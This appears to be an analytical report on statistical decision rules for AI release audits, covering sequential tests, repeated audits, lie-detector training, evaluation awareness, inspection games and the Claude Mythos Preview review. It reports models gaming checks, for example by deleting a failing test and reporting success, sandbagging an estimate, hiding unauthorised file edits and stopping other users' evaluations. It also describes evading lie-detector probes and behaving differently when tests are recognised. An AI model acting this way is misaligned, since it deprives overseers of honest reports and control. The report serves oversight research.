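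In the same example, knowing both quantities is worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values. Amin and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a disease so rare that neither a doctor's observations nor an AI system's advice could justify treatment on its own. The same is true of audits in the worked case at a loss ratio of 2, where the threshold for action is a 33% probability of misalignment. One flag raises the probability only to 23%, so a single audit is worthless. Two flags from independent audits raise it to 82%, and the two audits together are worth about 0.02 units, half the value of perfect information.

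### Three zones

These values leave out the cost of the audit. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer included the cost of testing and derived two thresholds that bound the range in which a doctor should order a test. Kohn (2009) sets out the algebra in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*.

Let p be the prior, s the audit's sensitivity, f its false-positive rate and T its cost. R and H are again the losses from a wrong release and a wrong halt. The developer has three strategies:

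release without an audit: p × R

halt without an audit: (1 − p) × H

audit, then follow the result: p × (1 − s) × R + (1 − p) × f × H + T

At the lower threshold, releasing without an audit has the same expected loss as auditing. Setting the first line equal to the third and simplifying gives

p × s × R = (1 − p) × f × H + T

The left side is the loss that the audit prevents by catching misaligned models. The right side is the loss it adds through false alarms, plus its cost. To solve for the odds, write T as p × T + (1 − p) × T and collect the terms:

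p/(1 − p) = (f × H + T)/(s × R − T)

If the audit costs 0.05 units, this is (0.05 + 0.05)/(15 − 0.05), or about 0.0067, which is a probability of about 0.7%.

At the upper threshold, halting without an audit has the same expected loss as auditing. Setting the second line equal to the third gives

p/(1 − p) = ((1 − f) × H − T)/((1 − s) × R + T)

This is (0.95 − 0.05)/(5 + 0.05), or about 0.178, a probability of about 15%.

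The developer should therefore release without an audit if its prior is below 0.7%, halt without one if it is above 15%, and audit in between. At the 2% prior of the worked case, the audit brings a net gain of about 0.20 units (0.251 − 0.05).

The middle zone narrows as the audit becomes more expensive or less accurate. In the next table, the weaker audit catches 50% of misaligned models and flags 10% of sound ones. All the numbers are invented.

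| Cost of the audit | Priors that justify the standard audit | Priors that justify the weaker audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% to 16% | 1.0% to 8.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.7% to 15% | 1.5% to 7.8% |
| 0.25 | 2.0% to 12% | 3.5% to 6.0% |
| 0.50 | 3.7% to 7.6% | None |

At a prior of 2%, the standard audit has a value of 0.251, so it is barely worth running if it costs 0.25. If it costs more than about 0.67, it is not worth running at any prior.

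Uncertainty about the audit's sensitivity affects this choice less than one might expect. Anthropic's four exercises with deliberately misaligned models gave a range of about 28% to 95%. With the invented false-positive rate and a cost of 0.05, the middle zone, where testing further is the best choice, covers priors from 1.8% to 5.9% if sensitivity is 28%, and from 0.5% to 46% if it is 95%. A developer with a 2% prior should run the audit in both cases, though it gains almost nothing from doing so at 28%.

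### When one more test is not enough

The three-zone rule considers only one further test, so it can lead a developer to stop testing too soon. In the worked case, the probability of misalignment after a flag is 23%, which is above 15%, so the developer halts under the rule. A second independent audit of the same quality could not change that decision, because even if it cleared the model, the probability would fall only to 7.5%, still above the action threshold of 4.8%.

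Two further clearances, however, would reduce it to 2.1%, low enough to release the model. Suppose the developer commits to running up to two more independent audits, halting at the first flag and releasing the model if both clear it. Its expected loss is then about 0.46 units, including the cost of the audits, compared with 0.77 for halting at once. If the initial audit clears the model, a further audit is much less useful, because it would reduce the expected loss by only roughly what the audit costs.

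Abraham Wald developed a general method for repeated testing during the Second World War and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). According to Coleman's lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the method grew out of a problem that Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered as analysts in the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University.

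The tester starts at 1 and multiplies by the likelihood ratio of each new result. If the product reaches an upper bound, the tester stops and accepts one hypothesis, here that the model is misaligned. If it falls to a lower bound, the tester accepts that the model is sound. Otherwise, testing continues. If a is the acceptable chance of condemning a sound model and b the acceptable chance of passing a misaligned one, the bounds are approximately

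upper bound = (1 − b)/a

lower bound = b/(1 − a)

For error rates of 5%, the thresholds are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, or about 0.053. With independent copies of the invented audit, one flag gives a product of only 15, so testing continues. Two flags in a row give 225, which ends the test. Three clearances in a row give about 0.018, which is below the lower threshold and also ends the test.

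The method is more practical for transcripts, which are easy to produce. Suppose a detector flags 1% of an honest model's high-stakes transcripts and 4% of those from a model that sometimes deceives. Each flag multiplies the product by 4, and each unflagged transcript multiplies it by 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97. Three flags in quick succession or 96 transcripts without a flag would end the test. By Wald's approximation, the test needs about 160 transcripts on average if the model is honest and about 100 if it sometimes deceives. A fixed-size test with the same error limits would need about 300.

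That saving is typical of Wald's test, which often needs at most half as many observations as a fixed-sample test, according to *Sequential probability ratio test* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

As with two audits, multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if the results are conditionally independent. If one quirk of the detector causes three false alarms on similar transcripts, the product still reaches 64, and the tester rejects the model on effectively one piece of evidence.

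The model's true rate of deception may also lie between the two hypotheses. If it deceived just often enough for the detector to flag about 2.2% of its transcripts, the product would neither rise nor fall on average, and the two verdicts would be about equally likely. A developer should therefore use the lowest rate of deception it would consider unacceptable as its second hypothesis, and limit the number of transcripts.

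Bounds of 19 and 1/19 also don't depend on the prior or the losses. With a 2% prior, a product of 19 gives a 28% probability of misalignment, well above the 4.8% action threshold. With a 0.1% prior, it gives only 1.9%, so a developer that halted at that bound would be acting against its own estimates. The upper bound should be at least the odds at the action threshold divided by the prior odds, which is 2.45 in the worked case and about 50 with a 0.1% prior.

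### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medical researchers face a similar choice when early results from a trial suggest that one treatment is better. Stopping could spare patients an inferior treatment, but the early difference may be due to chance. An independent monitoring board usually reviews the results at planned interim analyses and advises whether to continue.

Most trials use p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatments are equally good. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05, which limits the false-positive rate to 5% if they test the data once. If they test five times at equal intervals and stop at the first value below 0.05, the rate rises to about 14%.

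*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares three ways to correct for this. The table gives the p-value thresholds for a trial with five equally spaced analyses.

| Rule | First four analyses | Final analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pocock | Below 0.016 each time | Below 0.016 |
| Peto | Below 0.001 each time | Below 0.05 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | Very strict at first, then less so | Below about 0.04 |

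The O'Brien-Fleming rule requires the strongest evidence when there is the least data. Wald's test needs no correction for repeated looks, because its bounds already allow for a look after every observation. If a model is sound and the tester has the likelihood ratios right, the chance that their product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the testing lasts.

Researchers in Leuven, Belgium, ended a trial of blood sugar control early after an interim analysis favoured the treatment. The trial, reported in 2001, included 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive care unit, half of whom received insulin to keep their blood sugar within a low, narrow range. Relias Media reported in *Intensive Insulin Therapy Reduces Morbidity and Mortality in Critically Ill Surgical Patients* that 4.6% of the patients under tight control died, compared with 8.0% of the others.

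A second trial at the same hospital, in medical patients, found no overall reduction in deaths. Many professional organisations nevertheless recommended tight control, and hospitals adopted it fairly quickly, according to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*. Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009) then reported the much larger NICE-SUGAR trial in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*. Among its 6,104 patients, 27.5% of those under tight control died, compared with 24.9% of the others. Dangerously low blood sugar affected 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the others.

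Trials stopped early tend to exaggerate benefits, because a trial is most likely to cross its stopping boundary when chance has pushed its results upwards. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* calls this stopping at a "random high". This may explain part of the Leuven result, but the two trials also differed in their patients and in the blood sugar they allowed in the comparison group. *Sepsis as CNS-governed metabolic triage* argues that doctors have misread the whole series of insulin trials. The safest conclusion is that hospitals gave too much weight to one early result from one place.

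A developer could make a worse mistake by repeating an audit until the model passes. If it runs up to three independent audits and releases the model at the first clearance, a misaligned model has a 58% chance of release, compared with 25% after a single audit. The developer can avoid this mistake by counting every result. For example, two flags and a clearance multiply the odds of misalignment by about 59, which raises a 2% prior to 55%. An audit report should therefore list every test the developer ran, much as the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks researchers to explain a trial's interim analyses and stopping guidelines.

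Ciolino and colleagues advise monitoring boards to set their boundaries in advance but treat them as guidance, because other facts about a trial may matter. That discretion is easier to justify for an independent board than for a developer judging its own product. A developer that departs from its stated boundaries should at least have to explain why to someone with no stake in the release.

### Choosing the next test

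If the result of a first audit is unwelcome or doubtful, the developer can choose among several further tests. Running the same audit again is rarely the best choice, since it is likely to repeat the same errors. A method with different errors is better, but the kind of accuracy it needs depends on the first result. The next table uses invented numbers to compare two independent tests at a loss ratio of 20, before counting their costs.

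| Second test | Value after a flag | Value after a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 75% of misaligned models, flags 5% of sound ones | 0 | 0.03 |
| Catches 90% of misaligned models, flags 20% of sound ones | 0.14 | 0 |

If a model is flagged, the developer will halt unless new evidence is reassuring enough. Only a test that misses few misaligned models can provide that reassurance, even if it raises many false alarms. If the model is cleared, the developer will release it unless a new alarm is convincing, so the developer needs a test with few false alarms.

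Developers can also test the most likely innocent explanation for a flag. In the worked case, the audit flags 15 misaligned models and 49 sound ones. Suppose role-play caused 35 of the 49 false alarms, and the auditors repeat the audit without the fictional roles. Suppose the flag then disappears for 90% of the models flagged because of role-play, 10% of the other sound models and 5% of the misaligned ones. If the flag disappears, the probability of misalignment falls to about 2%, and the developer can release the model. If it persists, the probability rises to 47%. This test is worth about 0.28 units for each flagged model, twice as much as the more sensitive general test in the table. Rerunning prompts is also usually inexpensive.

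If role-play had caused only 10 of the 49 false alarms, the same test would not affect the decision. Even if the flag disappeared, the probability of misalignment would still be 5.5%, and the developer would halt anyway. Auditors should therefore record what caused earlier false alarms, so that they know which explanation to test first.

The developer can also learn from a period of closely monitored use by a few people. Use can reveal faults that a short review misses, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. Unlike an audit, however, use exposes people and systems to the model before the developer knows whether it is dangerous.

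Suppose, again with invented numbers, that limited use costs 0.1 units in delay if the model is sound and does 1 unit of harm if it is misaligned. It reveals half of misaligned models, raises no false alarms, and leads to a full release if nothing goes wrong. The expected loss is then

p × (1 + 0.5 × 20) + (1 − p) × 0.1

Limited use has a lower loss than either immediate release or a halt when the probability of misalignment is between about 1.1% and 7.6%. At 2%, its loss is 0.32, compared with 0.40 for immediate release and 0.20 for buying the audit for 0.05 units. If the audit has flagged the model, the probability is 23%, and limited use is far worse than halting.

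The benefit of limited use depends on misaligned models revealing themselves. If only a tenth of them did so, limited use would not be the best option at any prior. It is therefore a reasonable way to look for reckless or erratic behaviour, but a poor way to find a model that is waiting for a better opportunity.

### Do AI models look before they act?

AI agents increasingly make such choices themselves, such as whether to run a check before changing a system. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tests how models make these choices with a benchmark called SAFE. A model plays a professional, such as a clinical director, who can deploy an AI system immediately or inspect safety evidence first. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. The scenarios vary the penalty for inspecting, the probability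 of finding an issue and its likely severity.

| Model | Inspected, all scenarios | Negligible to high severity | 10% to 70% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% to nearly 100% | Nearly 100% throughout |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% |

Severity affected the models' decisions much more than probability did, although nearly all their explanations compared expected gains and losses. If every issue led to a failure and inspection always found it, inspecting would be worth 150 points times the probability, or 15 points at 10% and 105 at 70%. A model that loses 30 points by inspecting should therefore inspect at 70% but not at 10%. But the weak response to probability is only partly a mistake, because some of the issues are harmless documentation errors, for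 which the probability should hardly matter, and the benchmark does not give the chance that an issue causes a failure.

In a selected set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when inspection was free and brought no obligations. When it cost 60 points, the rates fell to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3. Tafveez chose many of these scenarios because models had tended not to inspect in them, so the rates would probably be higher in a typical set. Each scenario is also a single prompt that explicitly offers the inspection, so the task is easier than noticing unprompted that a check is missing.

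When inspection was free but a finding would require a fix that might delay or cancel the project, o3's inspection rate fell from 100% to 40%. It rose to 86% when Tafveez kept the duty to fix the issue but removed the mention of delay or cancellation. Free information can't have a negative value for someone who uses it correctly and can ignore it, but o3 would have had to act on what it found. A company that must halt after a bad audit result has a similar incentive not to commission the audit, which is a reason to require the audit as well as the response to it.

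## Tests that the model or its developer can influence

The error rates of an alignment audit are less stable than those of a medical scanner. A tumour does not change in response to a new scanner, so doctors can measure the scanner's error rates once and rely on them for similar patients. In an alignment audit, the developer can choose the tests, repeat the audit, or retrain a model that fails, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Any of these can raise the share of misaligned models that pass, often without anyone intending to cheat.

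### Repeating an audit until the model passes

The invented audit in the worked case misses 25% of misaligned models. If a developer runs it five times on a misaligned model and the errors are independent, the chance that the model passes at least once is 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. A sound model almost always passes at least once too, so someone who hears only that the model passed learns very little.

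| Attempts allowed | Misaligned models that pass at least once | Probability of misalignment after a reported pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 44% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 76% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 94% | 1.9% |

With ten attempts, the reported pass leaves the probability almost at the 2% prior.

Even honest staff can bias an audit toward passing. When they distrust an alarm, they may look for a bug in the audit, fix it and run the audit again. If they never look for bugs after a pass, they are selecting for passes.

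When audits make independent errors, agreement between them is more valuable, but this kind of selection lets more misaligned models through. If the same 25% of misaligned models escaped detection every time, ten attempts would let through no more of them than one attempt would.

Choosing among several saved versions of a model causes the same problem when the versions share a fault. If five versions all have a fault that arose early in training, picking the one that passes is like auditing a single model five times. The choice would be harmless if each version's alignment were independent of the others', because the failed audits would then be no evidence about the version that passed.

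A limit on attempts helps if the developer sets it before seeing any result. If models get two attempts and need to pass only one, 44% of misaligned models get through. If they must pass both, only 6% of misaligned models get through, and 90% of sound models still pass.

Disclosing every run is better still, since readers can then count the flags too, but they need to know that the list is complete. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will tend to do so, because buyers treat silence as bad news. The argument fails when buyers can't tell whether the seller has anything to disclose. An outsider can't distinguish a developer that ran one audit from one that ran five and deleted four. An auditor that kept its own log would solve this, as would a public register where developers had to enter each audit before running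 it.

### Retraining after an alarm

Retraining changes the model, so a second audit tests a different model from the first. If the original model was misaligned, retraining may have removed the fault or may only have taught the model to hide it. The developer can't tell which from a clean result. In the worked case, a repaired model passes 95% of the time and a model with a perfectly hidden fault always passes, so a clean result is very slight evidence that the fault was hidden rather than removed. Any reassurance has to come from a reason to think that retraining was more likely to remove the fault than to hide it.

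In the worked case, 15 of the 64 flagged models are misaligned. We assume that the developer retrains all 64 and that each fault either disappears or becomes invisible to the audit. The next table gives the probability that a model is misaligned after an independent second audit clears it. The chances that retraining hides a fault instead of removing it are invented.

| Chance that retraining hides a fault | Probability of misalignment after a clean result |
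|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 22% |

In the last row, the second audit hardly changes the 23% probability that followed the flag. At a loss ratio of 20, a developer that has already retrained the model should release it only if the chance of hiding was below about 19%. If that chance was above about 30%, a clean result on the retrained model is less reassuring than one on the original model would have been.

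Retraining is probably more likely to hide a fault if the developer trains the model to stop triggering the audit, because a hidden fault then earns the same reward as a repaired one. If the developer instead finds and removes the training data that caused the fault, as Anthropic's researchers could do with the mistranslated prompts, the new training doesn't reward concealment.

### Training with a lie detector

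Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when such training produces honesty. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They used more advanced models, such as GPT-4o, to generate about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one example, a chief financial officer asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. According to the assistant's background notes, the app recommended unsuitable content to children, but in the deceptive answer, the assistant says that nothing unusual happened.

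The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They simulated a cheap labeller who preferred lies to the truth, and an expensive one who could recognise lies but judged only the answers that the probe flagged. An unnoticed lie earned 2 points, the truth 1 point and a caught lie −1. They turned these points into labels with a formula that favoured an unnoticed lie over the truth about 73% of the time, and a caught lie about 12% of the time. They then trained the model on these labels.

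Under this scheme, a lie that the probe misses still scores highest. Some models trained with GRPO, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores, gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time and evaded the probe. With DPO, which trains the model on fixed pairs of answers, the rate stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detector sensitivity. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, since a model that tries out its own answers can come across lies that the probe misses.

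GRPO also produced honest models when the probe was sensitive enough, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. The probe's sensitivity ranged from about 35% with almost no false positives to 99.8% with a 25% false-positive rate. Every false positive sends a truthful answer to the expensive labeller, so a developer that wants to save money has a reason to choose the less sensitive settings, which are more likely to produce evasion.

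*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2026) is a follow-up that tested larger models. It used Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and held the drift from the starting model roughly constant. When the probe caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of the smallest model's answers after training and 14% of the largest model's. The improvement with size was robust only when the probe's sensitivity was at least 80%. At high sensitivities, replacing the expensive labeller with an automatic penalty for every flagged answer worked about as well.

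The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still high. A detector that still caught 99% of lies would miss lies in at most 1% of answers, even if the model lied every time. The comparison isn't exact, because the study measured the final rates with a separate fixed cutoff, but it suggests that the probe was much less sensitive to the trained model's lies than to those in the original data.

The false-positive rate also changed. For models above 1 billion parameters, it was below 3% at 90% sensitivity when the researchers trained the probe on the same kind of examples it later classified, so a flag had a likelihood ratio above 30. When they trained the probe on a different dataset and used it on Qwen models, the rate exceeded 30%, so the ratio was below 3.

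Both studies deliberately gave models an incentive to lie, and they counted only lies that contradicted information in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering, and their limit on drift may be tighter than the limits used in some commercial training. The results show which conditions push a model towards honesty or evasion, but the percentages are not forecasts for a frontier model.

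### Keeping one detector out of training

A developer can train with one detector and reserve another, a held-out detector, for the release decision. The model then gets no direct reward for evading the held-out detector, but the two detectors may still share blind spots. When Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a new probe of the same design to the trained model's activations, the rate of undetected lies changed by no more than the normal variation between runs. The new probe apparently missed about as much as the old one, so a held-out detector should work on a different principle.

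An invented example shows how partial overlap would weaken a held-out detector. Two detectors each catch 75% of misaligned models, and the developer trains with only the first. After training, 60% of misaligned models completely evade the first detector, and half of those also completely evade the second. The first detector's sensitivity falls to 30% and the second's to about 53%. With a 5% false-positive rate, a clean result from the second detector now halves the odds of misalignment, but before the training it would have cut them almost to a quarter.

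A held-out detector also becomes less informative with repeated use. If a developer retrains the model after each alarm and stops when the alarms stop, the detector has become part of the training process. Ignoring an alarm would be worse, so the developer can use it to look for the cause of the fault, repair that cause, and reserve a different method for the final check. Few developers will have many sufficiently different methods, so they should use the final one sparingly.

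### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Anthropic looked for it inside Claude Mythos Preview with two tools. To build the first, researchers wrote up the same situations in two sets of synthetic prompts, only one of which said that the situation was a test. The difference between the two sets' average activations gave them a direction for scoring new activations. The second tool produced a written description of the model's activations just before each reply, and another language model judged whether the description mentioned a test.

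The researchers first removed audit transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. In the remaining transcripts, 7.6% of the model's turns showed evaluation awareness and another 9.4% were ambiguous. The model usually didn't mention its suspicion. In one scenario, it refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium on an illegal marketplace and discussed the danger of nuclear proliferation, while the description of its activations mentioned a safety evaluation.

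For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's internal coding work and found signs of evaluation awareness in seven, or 0.3%. This suggests the tool detects something real, but coding is much less dramatic than an audit, and Anthropic says false readings may be more common in high-stakes real use. The first tool's scores were noisy and correlated only weakly with the second tool's judgements.

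The model also seemed to think about graders during training. In one task, it had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The word descriptions referred to grading across about a tenth of the transcript, but the model's own text never did. Sparse autoencoder features showed no sign of it either, possibly because the feature dictionary was too small, as Anthropic suspects. Anthropic did not test whether these thoughts affected the model's behavior.

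Anthropic did run such a test for evaluation awareness in audits, on an early version of the model. Researchers suppressed three directions in the model's activations, which represented being in a test, being under observation, and behaving differently when unobserved. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with this suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

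One explanation is that the model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. Another is that the suppressed directions also represent some of its general wariness about suspicious requests, which would fit the increase in cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's control directions had weaker or unclear effects, but they came from neutral sentences, such as ones about a train arriving at or leaving a station, so they can't separate the two explanations. Directions from prompts about danger unrelated to testing would be a better control.

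Newer Claude models seem to act on this recognition more often. For its November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript, and a judge score it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which is a share of turns rather than transcripts and was measured with a different method.

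cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The criticism is fair, because a reader needs both to adjust the audit result. A "concrete choice" could be a decision to refuse a harmful request, or just a remark that the scenario looks artificial.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's agent safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one had large and opposite effects on its success rate. The gap was largest for models that most often stated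 a wrong purpose. In such cases, a test could produce extra false alarms as well as extra misses.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, which used a probe and steering to study open-weight models, also describes some models that try harder to pass tests and others that comply more readily with harmful requests because real consequences seem unlikely.

Misses are the greater worry if the model is misaligned, because it then has something to hide. Suppose, as an invented example, that a misaligned model recognises the audit from the worked case 40% of the time and behaves well enough to pass whenever it does. The audit's sensitivity falls from 75% to 45%, and a clearance lowers the probability of misalignment from 2% to 1.2% instead of to 0.5%. A flag would still be useful, with a likelihood ratio of 9. If the model recognised the audit 90% of the time, a clearance would lower the probability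 only to 1.9%. The 43% figure can't be used in this calculation, because it is a percentage of transcripts rather than whole audits and comes from a model that nobody has shown to be misaligned.

peralice found a possible example of a clean result that did not carry over. On a set of honeypot tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average and almost never in most environments, while Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30%. But on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 did cheat. One task is little evidence, but it fits the possibility that the model had learned to recognise honeypots more than it had learned not to cheat.

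Outside reviewers have discounted clean results for this reason. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that evaluation awareness was METR's main concern about the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. METR rated its agreement as "Uncertain" for the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

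An aligned model can also recognise a test, so recognition alone is not a sign of misalignment. Anthropic's written principles for Claude ask it to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, and allow it to say when it does. The concern is whether recognition changes the model's behaviour, which suppression experiments can help measure. A developer could run its audit with and without suppression and report both results, ideally for the final version of the model.

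Preventing models from recognizing tests is harder. A speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* described a short training run in which evaluation awareness increased even though researchers had filtered out every example that showed it. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing details of specific tests and monitoring systems from the text that models first learn from. Cam expects this to be somewhat useful but says the case for it relies heavily on intuition and conceptual argument.

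### Inspection games

So far this report has treated the chance that a model is misaligned as fixed, for the audit to uncover. In an inspection game, the chance of a violation depends on the inspections. The mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed an early version in 1962 for arms-control agreements in which one country might secretly test weapons and the other could make only a limited number of inspections.

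A version for AI might have a developer that can skip a costly safety step and a regulator that can pay for a thorough inspection. Skipping the step saves the developer g, but it pays a penalty F if the regulator catches it. An inspection costs the regulator c and catches a violation with probability s, which avoids a loss L. If the regulator inspects with probability q and the developer skips the step with probability v, then

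the developer gains by skipping when g > q × s × F

the regulator gains by inspecting when v × s × L > c

If the regulator never inspected, the developer would always skip the step. If the regulator always inspected, the developer would never skip it, and the inspections would be a waste of money. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably, at rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing:

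q = g/(s × F)

v = c/(s × L)

With invented values of 1 for g, 10 for F, 0.5 for c, 20 for L and 75% for s, the regulator inspects about 13% of the time and the developer skips the step about 3% of the time. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate but leaves the violation rate unchanged, because the regulator inspects less as the developer becomes more cautious. Cheaper or more sensitive inspections do reduce violations. A regulator that can credibly commit in advance to inspecting 14% of the time does better still, because the developer's best response is then never to skip the step.

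The model fits the relationship between a developer and an outside inspector fairly well, since both can weigh consequences and know the rules. It also shows why a prior from a period of strict inspection may be too low once inspections become rare.

Deterrence by random inspection fits an AI model less well. A sound model does not break rules just because the expected penalty is small, and nobody knows what a misaligned model would count as a gain or a penalty. Random inspection also deters only a party that can't tell when it is being inspected, so a model that recognises tests could behave well during them and badly the rest of the time. Monitoring a random sample of real use avoids this weakness, because the monitored work is no different from the rest. But a stable violation rate of 3% would not be reassuring if a single violation could be catastrophic.

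### When the developer designs the test

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced Bayesian persuasion in a 2011 paper of that name. A sender who wants a particular decision chooses what information to produce. A receiver who knows exactly how the sender chose it applies Bayes' rule correctly and then decides. Their example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

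Put a developer in the prosecutor's place and a regulator in the judge's. They agree that a new model has a 30% chance of being sound, and the regulator will approve it if that chance reaches 50%. With no test, it would refuse. With a perfect test, it would approve 30% of the time. The developer can do better with a test that passes every sound model and 3/7 of misaligned ones. Out of 100 such models, the results would be:

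| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30 | 0 |
| Misaligned | 30 | 40 |

Half of the models that pass are sound, which is just enough for the regulator to approve them, so it approves 60 of the 100 models. Nobody has lied to it or hidden a result. But it makes the right decision for 70 models, the same number as if it had refused all 100 without a test, so only the developer benefits from the test.

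If the regulator requires a probability of soundness t, and the prior p is lower than t, the highest probability of approval the developer can obtain is p/t. Here that is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A stricter standard leaves less room for persuasion. At the action threshold for a loss ratio of 20, the regulator would require a 95.2% chance that the model is sound, and the maximum would fall to about 32%.

In the worked case, however, the model already has a 98% chance of being sound. A regulator with the same 95.2% standard would approve it without an audit, so a developer that cared only about approval would not run one. With a 99% standard (a loss ratio of about 100), the developer would need only a test that flags about half of misaligned models and no sound ones. A regulator that wants a more sensitive test has to specify the test, or at least a minimum sensitivity.

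Developers have much of the sender's power. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Outside evaluators reduce that power but don't remove it. METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.2, but not its alignment, under an unpaid agreement. It used access and some information that Anthropic provided. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

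In other ways the theory is too favourable to developers' audits. It assumes that the sender commits to a test in advance and reports the result whatever it is, while a developer may be able to repeat a test or leave out a result. It also assumes that the receiver knows the test's error rates, which nobody has measured for alignment audits. But a developer would suffer from releasing a dangerous model, so unlike the prosecutor in the example, it has reasons to want an informative test.

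The sender could also be the AI model itself, for example when a developer asks it to help assess its own work. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an AI system that knows the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions and wants a person to answer "yes" as often as possible. If the questions are independent, the person gains no accuracy from the system's best strategy. If they are related, the person may gain some accuracy, but never more than half of the gap between guessing from the prior and answering everything correctly. These proofs again assume that the person knows the system's strategy and that the system sticks to it, and a developer questioning a possibly misaligned model cannot count on either assumption.

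## How developers use this evidence in release decisions

Anthropic has described one release decision in enough detail to reconstruct it. In February 2026 it had to decide whether its staff could start using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Interpretability played a small part in that decision but contributed more to explaining what went wrong afterwards.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

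With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, including in coding tools that take many steps without asking for approval. Mythos Preview's capabilities had grown so much during training that the company added a 24-hour review. During that time, only a small group could use the model while alignment, interpretability and security staff examined it.

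Most of the assessments that Anthropic lists tested the model's behaviour. The team ran automated audits, measured how well the model could evade safeguards, and replayed a week of real coding requests. Security specialists tested whether it would steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Only one listed assessment, a version of the audit, intervened on the model's activations, using steering to suppress its recognition of tests. Anthropic's summary of the review doesn't report that run's result separately, so a reader can't tell how much it affected the recommendation.

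The model refused to steal weights or keys, even under pressure. In one case it told the user about malicious instructions in its prompt instead of following them. The team combined its findings into a recommendation to go ahead, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. Staff began using the model on 24 February.

The team had also noticed that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor. It could also do substantially more reasoning in a single forward pass (one run through the network, which produces one token), so it could more plausibly plan something without writing it down. Both abilities made a clean result less reassuring, because a review that relies on watching the model and reading its reasoning is more likely to miss problems.

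Wider use then revealed problems that the review had missed. One early version used a forbidden method to get the answer to an estimation question, then reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate. In another case, the model used an exploit to edit files it had no permission to change, and kept the edits out of the change history. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it stopped every user's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions.

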